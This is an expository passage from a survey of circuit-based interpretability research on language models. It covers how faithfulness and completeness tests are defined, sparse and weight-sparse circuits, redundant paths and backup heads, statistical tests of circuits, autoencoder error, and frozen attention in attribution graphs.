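Even with error nodes included, the feature-based copy can stop matching the original model when both are disturbed in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the 18-layer model. One layer after the disturbance, the effects on the two were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer.

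Neither score measures what determines where the model attends, since the graph holds attention patterns fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(b)", but it left out the most important step to explain, which is how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

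*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images. Each graph explains one feature at one step of the generation process, because a whole image would be far too much to explain at once. Merging the copies of each feature at different positions typically leaves a graph with 900 to 1,000 nodes and around 300,000 edges. Pruning with the same thresholds of 80% and 98% then removes much less than in the language model. It cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10, and raises the average relative error by about 4 percentage points. Pruning removes less partly because merging has already made the graph much smaller and because a rule keeps every error node.

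### Circuits made of neurons

Circuits made of neurons have no reconstruction error, because neurons are already part of the model, but many researchers expected such circuits to be too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports much smaller ones in Llama 3.1 8B for subject-verb agreement in four types of sentence. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. They used mean ablation and measured the logit difference between the two verbs.

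About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the researchers counted the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so the circuit contains less than 0.05% of the candidates.

Circuits built from the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which earlier comparisons had used, needed about 100 times as many nodes as circuits built from the layer's neurons. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles. The layer's second matrix then mixes the neurons' activations to produce the output.

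Ranking neurons with RelP also helped. It found smaller circuits than integrated gradients did, using one backward pass instead of ten. Like EAP, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activity by a gradient, but it computes the gradient with attention patterns, normalization and part of the MLP's nonlinear function frozen. With RelP, neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features.

However, the count of 200 neurons excludes the attention heads, which all keep working because the test ablates only neurons outside the circuit. It also excludes the connections between neurons. When the researchers selected edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

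They also studied questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, 257 neurons passed their cutoff, and they sorted 23 of these with especially clear meanings into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. These results show that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they can produce it without the other neurons.

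### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models that were more likely than ordinary ones to contain small circuits. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

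In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, a single coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible completions each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent to minimize

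task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

where c sets the price of a node. A node that is off keeps its average activity over the training data. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%, for the correct completion.

On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quotation mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

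Another small circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The unpruned model and ordinary models of similar ability both made this mistake. This is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure of the whole model on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

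The three circuits the researchers studied closely were among the simplest, and each took about a day of work, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable systems. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model along with maps that translate its activity into that of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

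### When a search finds the wrong circuit

Gradient descent trains the switches to give the right answers, whether or not the full model reaches them the same way. The search has a lot of freedom, because there are more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. Earlier researchers had found masks that did well on image tasks even in networks with random weights.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether this happens in weight-sparse language models. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue phrases such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. This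 was only a little harder than the sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", which took about 10 nodes.

Some circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the "she" or "he" task, an attention head in the full model focused on the name. The circuit contained none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model.

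The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss on the pruning prompts. Many of the resulting circuits had learned the wrong rule and gave almost no probability to the correct answer on same-gender prompts.

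Normalization may be part of the reason. Removing most nodes shrinks the final vector in the residual stream, and normalization then scales it back up, so a few nodes that contribute little in the full model can have a large effect in the circuit. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from a larger model then did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from a smaller model did worse, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

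Gao and colleagues replaced missing activity with averages, while Drori used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A researcher who replied to Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally seen the opposite, but found the evidence that nodes change roles very clear.

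Another reply suggested a tougher test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running. A circuit that works only because certain ablations happen to cancel out would fail this test. The opponent would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

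Drori's results cast doubt on the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The successful prediction from the bracket circuit is good evidence that at least some of the small circuits are real. The sixteenfold difference in size is less certain, because Gao and colleagues measured it with a similar pruning method and nobody has repeated the comparison with a method less prone to these failures.

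The same concern applies to other methods that learn what to keep by optimizing the output, including Edge Pruning and Matryoshka attribution. s-Trace and attribution-graph pruning are less likely to produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use, because they rank parts without checking whether the resulting subgraph gives the right answer. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for this reason, but says somebody should check.

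### Comparing the results

| Source | Subgraph | Rest of the model | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kervadec and colleagues | 0.1% of token-level edges | set to zero | the most likely token in ordinary text |
| Kervadec and colleagues | 1% of token-level edges | set to zero | the top 40 to 60% of the probability mass |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 55 nodes for one acronym | counted as unexplained, not ablated | a graph completeness score of 0.70 |
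| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | about 200 neurons | other neurons at their averages, attention intact | nearly all of the logit difference between two verbs |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 nodes and 9 weights in a sparse model | set to averages | the choice between two quotation marks |
| Drori | about 30 nodes in a sparse model | set to zero | over 95% accuracy on a nonsense task |

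A single subgraph can get very different percentages on different measures, so this table should not be read as a ranking. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its logit difference of 4 is the sum of contributions of +4, −2, +1 and +1. The next table compares three subgraphs of this model. Influence is the subgraph's share of the summed absolute contributions. Probability overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the subgraph's output distribution and the full model's.

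| Contributions kept | Influence | Logit difference | Probability overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −2 | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| +4, +1 and +1 | 75% | 150% | 98% |
| +4 only | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first two subgraphs have equal influence, but one has a logit difference three times as large as the other's. The third has the least influence but matches the full model perfectly because the contributions it leaves out cancel each other out. Probability overlap is high for all three because the full model assigns 98% probability to its answer, so even a large change in the logits barely changes the probabilities.

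In a real model, the measures also differ in what they cover. Influence describes a frozen copy of the model on one prompt, a logit difference compares only two answers, and probability mass includes the whole vocabulary.

The sizes can't be converted into one another either. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP layer at one token position counts as one edge in s-Trace but as 14,336 nodes in a neuron circuit.

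## Completeness: what still works when the strong paths are removed

A circuit can reproduce a behavior almost perfectly even though the rest of the model could produce the same behavior without it. Faithfulness tests can't detect this, because they ablate the remainder. Completeness tests instead ablate all or part of the circuit and measure what the model can still do. (The graph completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity and involves no ablation.)

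### Two tests

Wang and colleagues introduced a completeness test together with their name circuit. It removes the same set of components, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, then compares the scores that remain:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is a task score such as the average logit difference. For a complete circuit, this number is small for every K inside the circuit. If the model has a substitute for K and the circuit doesn't, removing K lowers the circuit's score more than the model's.

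The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They tried random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness.

A simpler test removes the entire circuit once and measures how much of the model's performance remains. If the circuit is complete, little or no performance should remain. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* because estimates from a sample of subsets can be unreliable. They trace the test to De Cao and colleagues (2022) and Bayazit and colleagues (2023).

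Niels and Iván, researchers in the 2023–24 winter cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, raised several objections to the subset test. K can be empty, in which case the formula just compares the circuit with the full model. Every unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete by definition, and a bad score doesn't show whether anything is missing. The test also never adds components to the circuit, so it can't show whether adding one would improve it.

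In one example, deleting a node makes a circuit complete. Node A computes the right answer, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1. The model adds up all three outputs, so the constants cancel. The score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. A circuit made of A and the +1 node is always off by one, so it scores 0 while the full model scores 1, giving an incompleteness of 1. Deleting the +1 node leaves A alone, which scores 1 and passes the completeness test for every K.

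Removing the whole circuit wouldn't have exposed this problem. Without A and the +1 node, the model outputs −1 and scores 0, so the faulty circuit looks complete. A circuit that contains the entire model also passes, because removing it leaves nothing to do the task. A removal test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the circuit's size and faithfulness.

### Three kinds of node

Chen and colleagues use three idealized nodes, each with two incoming paths, to explain why faithfulness and removal can give different results. An AND node needs both paths to produce its output, while an OR node needs only one of them. In an ADDER node, each path contributes separately to the output.

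They built all three in a one-layer toy transformer with zero ablation. Each path carries a value of 1, except path 2 of the ADDER, which carries 1.5. For a total input x, the AND node returns x − 1 when x is above 1 and zero otherwise, like the nonlinear block in earlier examples. The OR node returns x up to a maximum of 1, and the ADDER returns x.

| Paths left running | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
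| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Path 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that a researcher proposes path 1 as the circuit.

| Node | Output of the circuit alone | Output after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0% | 0% |
| OR | 100% | 100% |
| ADDER | 40% | 60% |

The percentages add up to 100 only for the ADDER. If a circuit recovers 85% of a behavior, the remainder doesn't necessarily supply the other 15%. It might be able to produce all of the behavior, or none of it.

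The two tests also lead to different circuits. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR node. The smallest circuit whose removal does the greatest possible damage needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND node. A search for a small, faithful circuit will therefore tend to discard the redundant paths that a completeness test checks for.

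### Searching in both directions

Most circuit searches use noising, which starts from the normal run and corrupts one edge at a time. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. In the toy model, changing path 1 has these effects on the output:

| Intervention on path 1 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt it while path 2 is normal | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Restore it while path 2 is corrupted | 0 | +1 | +1 |

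Noising misses the OR paths, and denoising misses the AND paths. How much a search misses depends on whether it tests each path with its earlier removals still in place. Removing path 1 from an OR node changes nothing, so ACDC leaves that path out. Path 2 is then essential, and ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested path 2 first, it would have kept path 1 instead. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two paths, and which one depends on its starting values. EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so both paths score close to zero and it may keep neither.

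Chen and colleagues run both a noising and a denoising search. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as ADDER if both do. The two searches must return the same number of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges appear in only one of them and get the wrong label. To produce a single circuit, they add the two effects in ACDC and EAP, and average the two sets of learned switches in Edge Pruning.

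They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the name task, the greater-than task and a pronoun task ("Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves"). Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising. The difference was largest for EAP, as the toy model predicts. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and clearly more faithful with EAP. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

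The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Across 30 random seeds, pairs of 1,000-edge Edge Pruning circuits for the name task differed in about 90 more edges with noising alone than with the combined method. This gap was 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP.

On the name task, the labels matched what researchers already knew about the heads. OR nodes received almost all their edges from heads with the same role, which suggests that these heads can substitute for one another. AND nodes mostly combined heads with different roles. The number of edges of each type is less informative because it depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges.

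Real nodes can also behave in ways that none of the three types captures. Suppose a node has three incoming paths and works only when at least two are intact. Corrupting one path changes nothing because two remain, and restoring one path when all three are corrupted changes nothing because one isn't enough. All three paths would score zero in both tests even though the node depends on them. Finding such a group would require intervening on several edges at once, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

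### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found redundancy of this sort in the name circuit. When they ablated the heads that copy the correct name, other heads copied it instead. These backup heads do this only when something disrupts the main ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called similar compensation the "hydra effect".

Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component does. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit difference of 4, and backup heads add 2 when it is ablated. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 1, so the head looks a third as important as it is in the normal run. Some repair may happen without backup heads, because normalization usually scales up what remains after a large contribution is removed.

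Backups also make it unclear what a complete circuit should contain. Niels and Iván describe a model with two subtasks, each worth half the score. Node A does one, and node B1 does the other while suppressing its backup, B2. The circuit of A and B1 scores 1, the same as the full model. If B1 is removed, the circuit scores 0.5, but the model still scores 1 because B2 takes over. To pass the subset test, the circuit must include B2, which contributes nothing in normal operation. Niels and Iván think this requirement is debatable. B2 seems unnecessary for describing how the model usually produces an answer, but a circuit without it would wrongly predict that removing B1 halves the model's score.

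Some redundant paths are active during normal operation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues found several parallel paths in Llama-2 7B that wrote the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. Each drew on a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the reasoning the model had already written. A description of how the model normally works would have to include all of these paths, even if the model could do without any single one.

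### Faithful circuits the model can do without

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measures both sides of the problem on the same circuits. It uses a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but lets only the eight most active through at a time, which makes individual neurons much easier to interpret than in an ordinary model.

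For each of 16 prompts, such as "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a search added neurons to a circuit according to their effect on the probability of the next word ("eat"). The researchers then set either all the other neurons or the circuit's own neurons to zero. They divided the word's probability in each case by its probability in the full model. With 20 neurons per circuit, the results were:

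| | Removal leaves at most 20% of the probability | Removal leaves more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone gives at least 95% | 10 prompts | 4 prompts |
| Circuit alone gives less than 95% | 1 prompt | 1 prompt |

Fourteen of the 16 circuits were highly faithful, but ablating the circuit removed most of the word's probability in only 11 of the 16 cases. Four of the highly faithful circuits failed this test.

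The clearest case is "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which the model completes with "mirror". Three neurons alone gave "mirror" 96% of the probability that the full model gives it, but removing those three still left 91%. A circuit of 20 neurons matched the full model, and removing it still left 62%. Korznikov and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign of redundant paths.

Measuring in probability may overstate this redundancy. The full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, and removing the 20 neurons lowers this to about 62%. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the drop is from about 6.9 to 0.5. By this measure, these neurons supplied over 90% of the support for "mirror", but the full model's log-odds were so high that it remained the most likely word. The attention heads also stayed active, so some of the remaining support may have come from them rather than from other neurons.

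The opposite pattern was also common. For the prompt that ends in "cry", removing three neurons was enough to eliminate at least 80% of the probability, but the circuit needed 15 neurons to reproduce 95% of it on its own. AND nodes behave this way because losing one essential part stops the whole computation. The circuits for nine prompts needed fewer neurons to pass the removal threshold than the faithfulness threshold, and those for six needed more.

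### A second route to the same fact

Redundancy also appears in larger models not designed to be easy to interpret. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative ways to recall a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for which the model's answer, "German", matches the answer in the data.

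In this study, a path is a list of the layers that process the words "Angela Merkel" when the model is asked for her mother tongue. The search starts at the embedding and skips as many layers as it can. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. The search then continues from the layer it reached.

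When searching for the primary path, the researchers required it to end by the earliest layer after which the name needed no further processing. They then dropped this limit and searched for an alternative path.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average steps in the primary path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average final layer of the primary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
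| Average final layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |

The alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper in the model. About a third of prompts in each model also had at least one working hybrid path that began like the primary path and finished like the alternative. One layer in the primary path sometimes did what took several layers in the alternative, so the two paths didn't simply repeat the same steps.

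The 80% figure includes any path that isn't identical to the primary one, so the two paths may share layers in many cases. But the greedy search returns only one alternative per prompt and could easily miss others, so Hochman and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the redundancy.

It is less clear that the models use these alternative paths in normal operation. The researchers say the deeper paths may just be leftovers from training. The paths also depend on what fills the skipped layers. When the researchers filled them with a copy of the most recent representation on the path instead of data about the other person, the alternative paths had about the same number of steps but ended around three or four layers deeper. The experiment does show that the models can recall a fact by another route when many of the usual layers carry the wrong information.

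### When several circuits pass

If the model contains interchangeable paths, a search may return any of them. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because more than one explanation fits the data. In toy networks trained on simple logical functions, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and found many that made no errors. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and the number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

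*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a random list of words. After seeing A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, the model should predict D. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models, with words of different frequencies and three separate samples of data for each condition.

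In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range. The circuits still performed about as well on another sample's test data as on their own, with average accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. All 75 circuits also passed the removal test. Without its circuit, a model answered at most one of 225 test prompts correctly.

Many different circuits can each be necessary because they overlap in steps that the task can't do without. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Removing any one circuit disables much of this shared core. A successful removal test therefore shows that the circuit includes something essential, but not that every edge in it is essential or that no other circuit would work.

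A stricter core made only of edges found in all five conditions performed much worse, recovering 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. The model therefore seems to require some of the edges that vary between circuits, but different selections of them work.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect when a model used two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word. One rule was to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorized answer. In the six models that clearly used separate components for the two rules, circuits for different rules shared far fewer edges than circuits for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. On the copying task, by contrast, edges that looked specific to one frequency range helped almost as much on the others.

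Because a single run can't distinguish stable edges from interchangeable ones, the study recommends repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. For an OR node, though, this rule might keep one path, both or neither, depending on how often the runs selected each one.

Deciding whether two circuits are similar can be difficult. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten highest-scoring attention heads had an average overlap of 0.666, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least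 one.

That overlap was mostly an artifact of how the procedure broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the procedure took tied heads in numerical order, which favored the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. Repeated extractions from a single model were also less stable than they appeared. Groups of connections from different runs overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

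Sheng and Fu also added a control to the basic removal test. Some of their proofs required several rules at once, and the circuits for these proofs contained nodes that didn't appear in the circuits for the individual rules. Sheng and Fu removed only these extra nodes from the sparse model. Its accuracy on proofs with several rules fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy on one task, which could also happen if the ablation damaged the model in general.

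### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned these ideas into statistical tests. Their three strictest tests ask whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** after the removal of the circuit, the model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
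- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The independence test can detect information that an average would hide. Suppose the full model's logit differences on four prompts are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and without the circuit they are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The average without the circuit is zero, as it would be if the circuit were complete, but the prompts are still in the same order, which suggests that the rest of the model carries some information about the answer. The order could also have a simpler cause, such as some names being more common than others.

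Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits built into models by hand and four discovered in trained models. The built-in circuits behaved as expected, but none of the discovered ones passed all three tests. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences did best, passing two, while the circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions passed only minimality. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the discovered circuits hardly changed how well they matched the model.

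A circuit passes one of these tests if the data give no significant evidence against it. A flawed circuit can therefore pass when the sample is small, and a circuit can fail over a trivial difference when the sample is very large. Shi and colleagues also offer easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and they found the discovered circuits were far from random. But beating random circuits can be easy. On the copying task, each of the 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

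Redundancy can also make it impossible for any circuit to pass all three strict tests. If a circuit contains only one of two paths into an OR node, the other path still works after the circuit is removed, so the circuit fails the independence test. If it contains both, removing either one doesn't change the circuit's output, so it fails the minimality test. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this conflict because it counts a component as necessary if removing it matters after some other part of the circuit is gone. Both paths into the OR node meet that condition, because removing either one matters once the other is gone.

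## Diffuse contributions: what lies in the remainder

Besides backup paths, the remainder that a circuit leaves out may contain noise, general machinery that nearly every task needs, weak effects that add up, or mechanisms that the search method can't detect. A circuit that misses 15% of a behavior may still fully explain the task if the missing part is all general machinery, but the explanation may lack its main step if the missing part is an undetected mechanism.

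### Telling the four apart

| What the remainder holds | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | detail in an MLP layer's output that later layers barely use | remove all of it at once on varied prompts and check that the predictions stay the same |
| General machinery | features for "this is a math problem" in addition prompts | ablate it and compare the damage on this task with the damage on others |
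| Weak effects that add up | neurons that each slightly favor the right sum | ablate them in larger and larger groups |
| Mechanisms the method can't see | the reason an attention head focuses on one answer option | intervene on whatever the method held fixed |

Transcoders learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output whether or not the rest of the model uses it, so noise in what they reconstruct can be mistaken for something important. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tried a simpler replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the result. This reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect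 on behavior. The comparison somewhat favors the simpler replacement, because training also optimized its linear map to match the model's predictions.

General machinery is necessary for a behavior but reveals little about what is specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave "boring" features, such as those for math problems, out of their simplified diagrams, and they don't measure how much of the behavior these diagrams account for. Resample ablation with another addition problem would barely change these features, just as it preserves the grammar in the name task.

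### What error nodes contain

Error nodes are the most visible gap in an attribution graph. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace a path back through them. In one graph for a disguised malware request, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Researchers often call the unexplained activity that these nodes represent "dark matter".

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated whether it has any structure. For models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted a linear map B from a layer's activity x to the autoencoder's error:

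error = Bx + nonlinear error

They fitted the map on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The error is calculated from x, so some relationship was inevitable, but random noise would not have been this predictable. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

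The linear part shrank as the autoencoders grew, which suggests that it contains features they hadn't yet learned. With the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, though it shrank slightly in some others. Larger dictionaries of this type may therefore never eliminate the error. The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the autoencoder's output, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to its size.

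Attempts to reduce the error have had modest success. Engels and colleagues used a better procedure to choose the active features, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Features from the components just before the layer predicted another 6 to 10% of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders only on clinical text, which had smaller errors than general-purpose autoencoders, but a larger share of the error was nonlinear. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder distribute its active features unevenly across layers. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the graph completeness score by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer.

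However, a lower error doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. The two transcoders in a pair shared about 20,000 features when each had 256,000, and only 22,000 when each had a million. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activity separately, and about half of the shared features closely matched a single neuron. Most of the extra features in the larger dictionaries depended on the starting values, so it is doubtful that they correspond to distinct parts of the model.

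### Frozen attention

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, the graph for the World War II question could not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) recovers part of the missing explanation.

A head's attention score, before softmax, is the product of a query vector and a key vector. If each vector is a sum of contributions from features, the score splits into pairs:

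score = (Σ q_i) · (Σ k_j) = Σ Σ q_i · k_j

Here q_i is feature i's contribution at the receiving position, and k_j is feature j's contribution at the source. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

In the multiple-choice example, the researchers found that a small group of heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B (1945), and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When they weakened these features on option B and added them to the other options, the model's answer changed accordingly. But they could not explain how the model computed these features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

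A graph with frozen attention can also miss what determines the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from similar features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carried this input. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

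The method still has gaps. Softmax normalizes attention scores across positions, so a head may focus on one position because something lowered the scores of the others. The pairwise terms include these negative effects, but researchers have to look for them by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features and calculates how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

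### Features that matter because they are inactive

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature staying off. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and that features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

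Suppose that a "can't answer" feature turns on when its total input exceeds 1. A question contributes +3 and a familiar name contributes −4, so the total is −1 and the feature stays off. The graph then has no node for the feature and no edge for the −4, even though the model would have declined to answer without the −4.

Comparing two prompts can reveal such a feature. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts naming the basketball player Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin", and examined features that were active for at least one of them. This requires a good guess about which prompts to compare, because otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. They suggest narrowing the search to features that become active when a single other feature is ablated, but this would miss a feature that two others suppress independently.

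### Addition as a sum of heuristics

Many small effects can together produce a behavior, as in addition and subtraction. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a circuit of MLP layers and a few attention heads had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. This score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were correct. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for high faithfulness. This comes to about 3,200 neurons for each operation.

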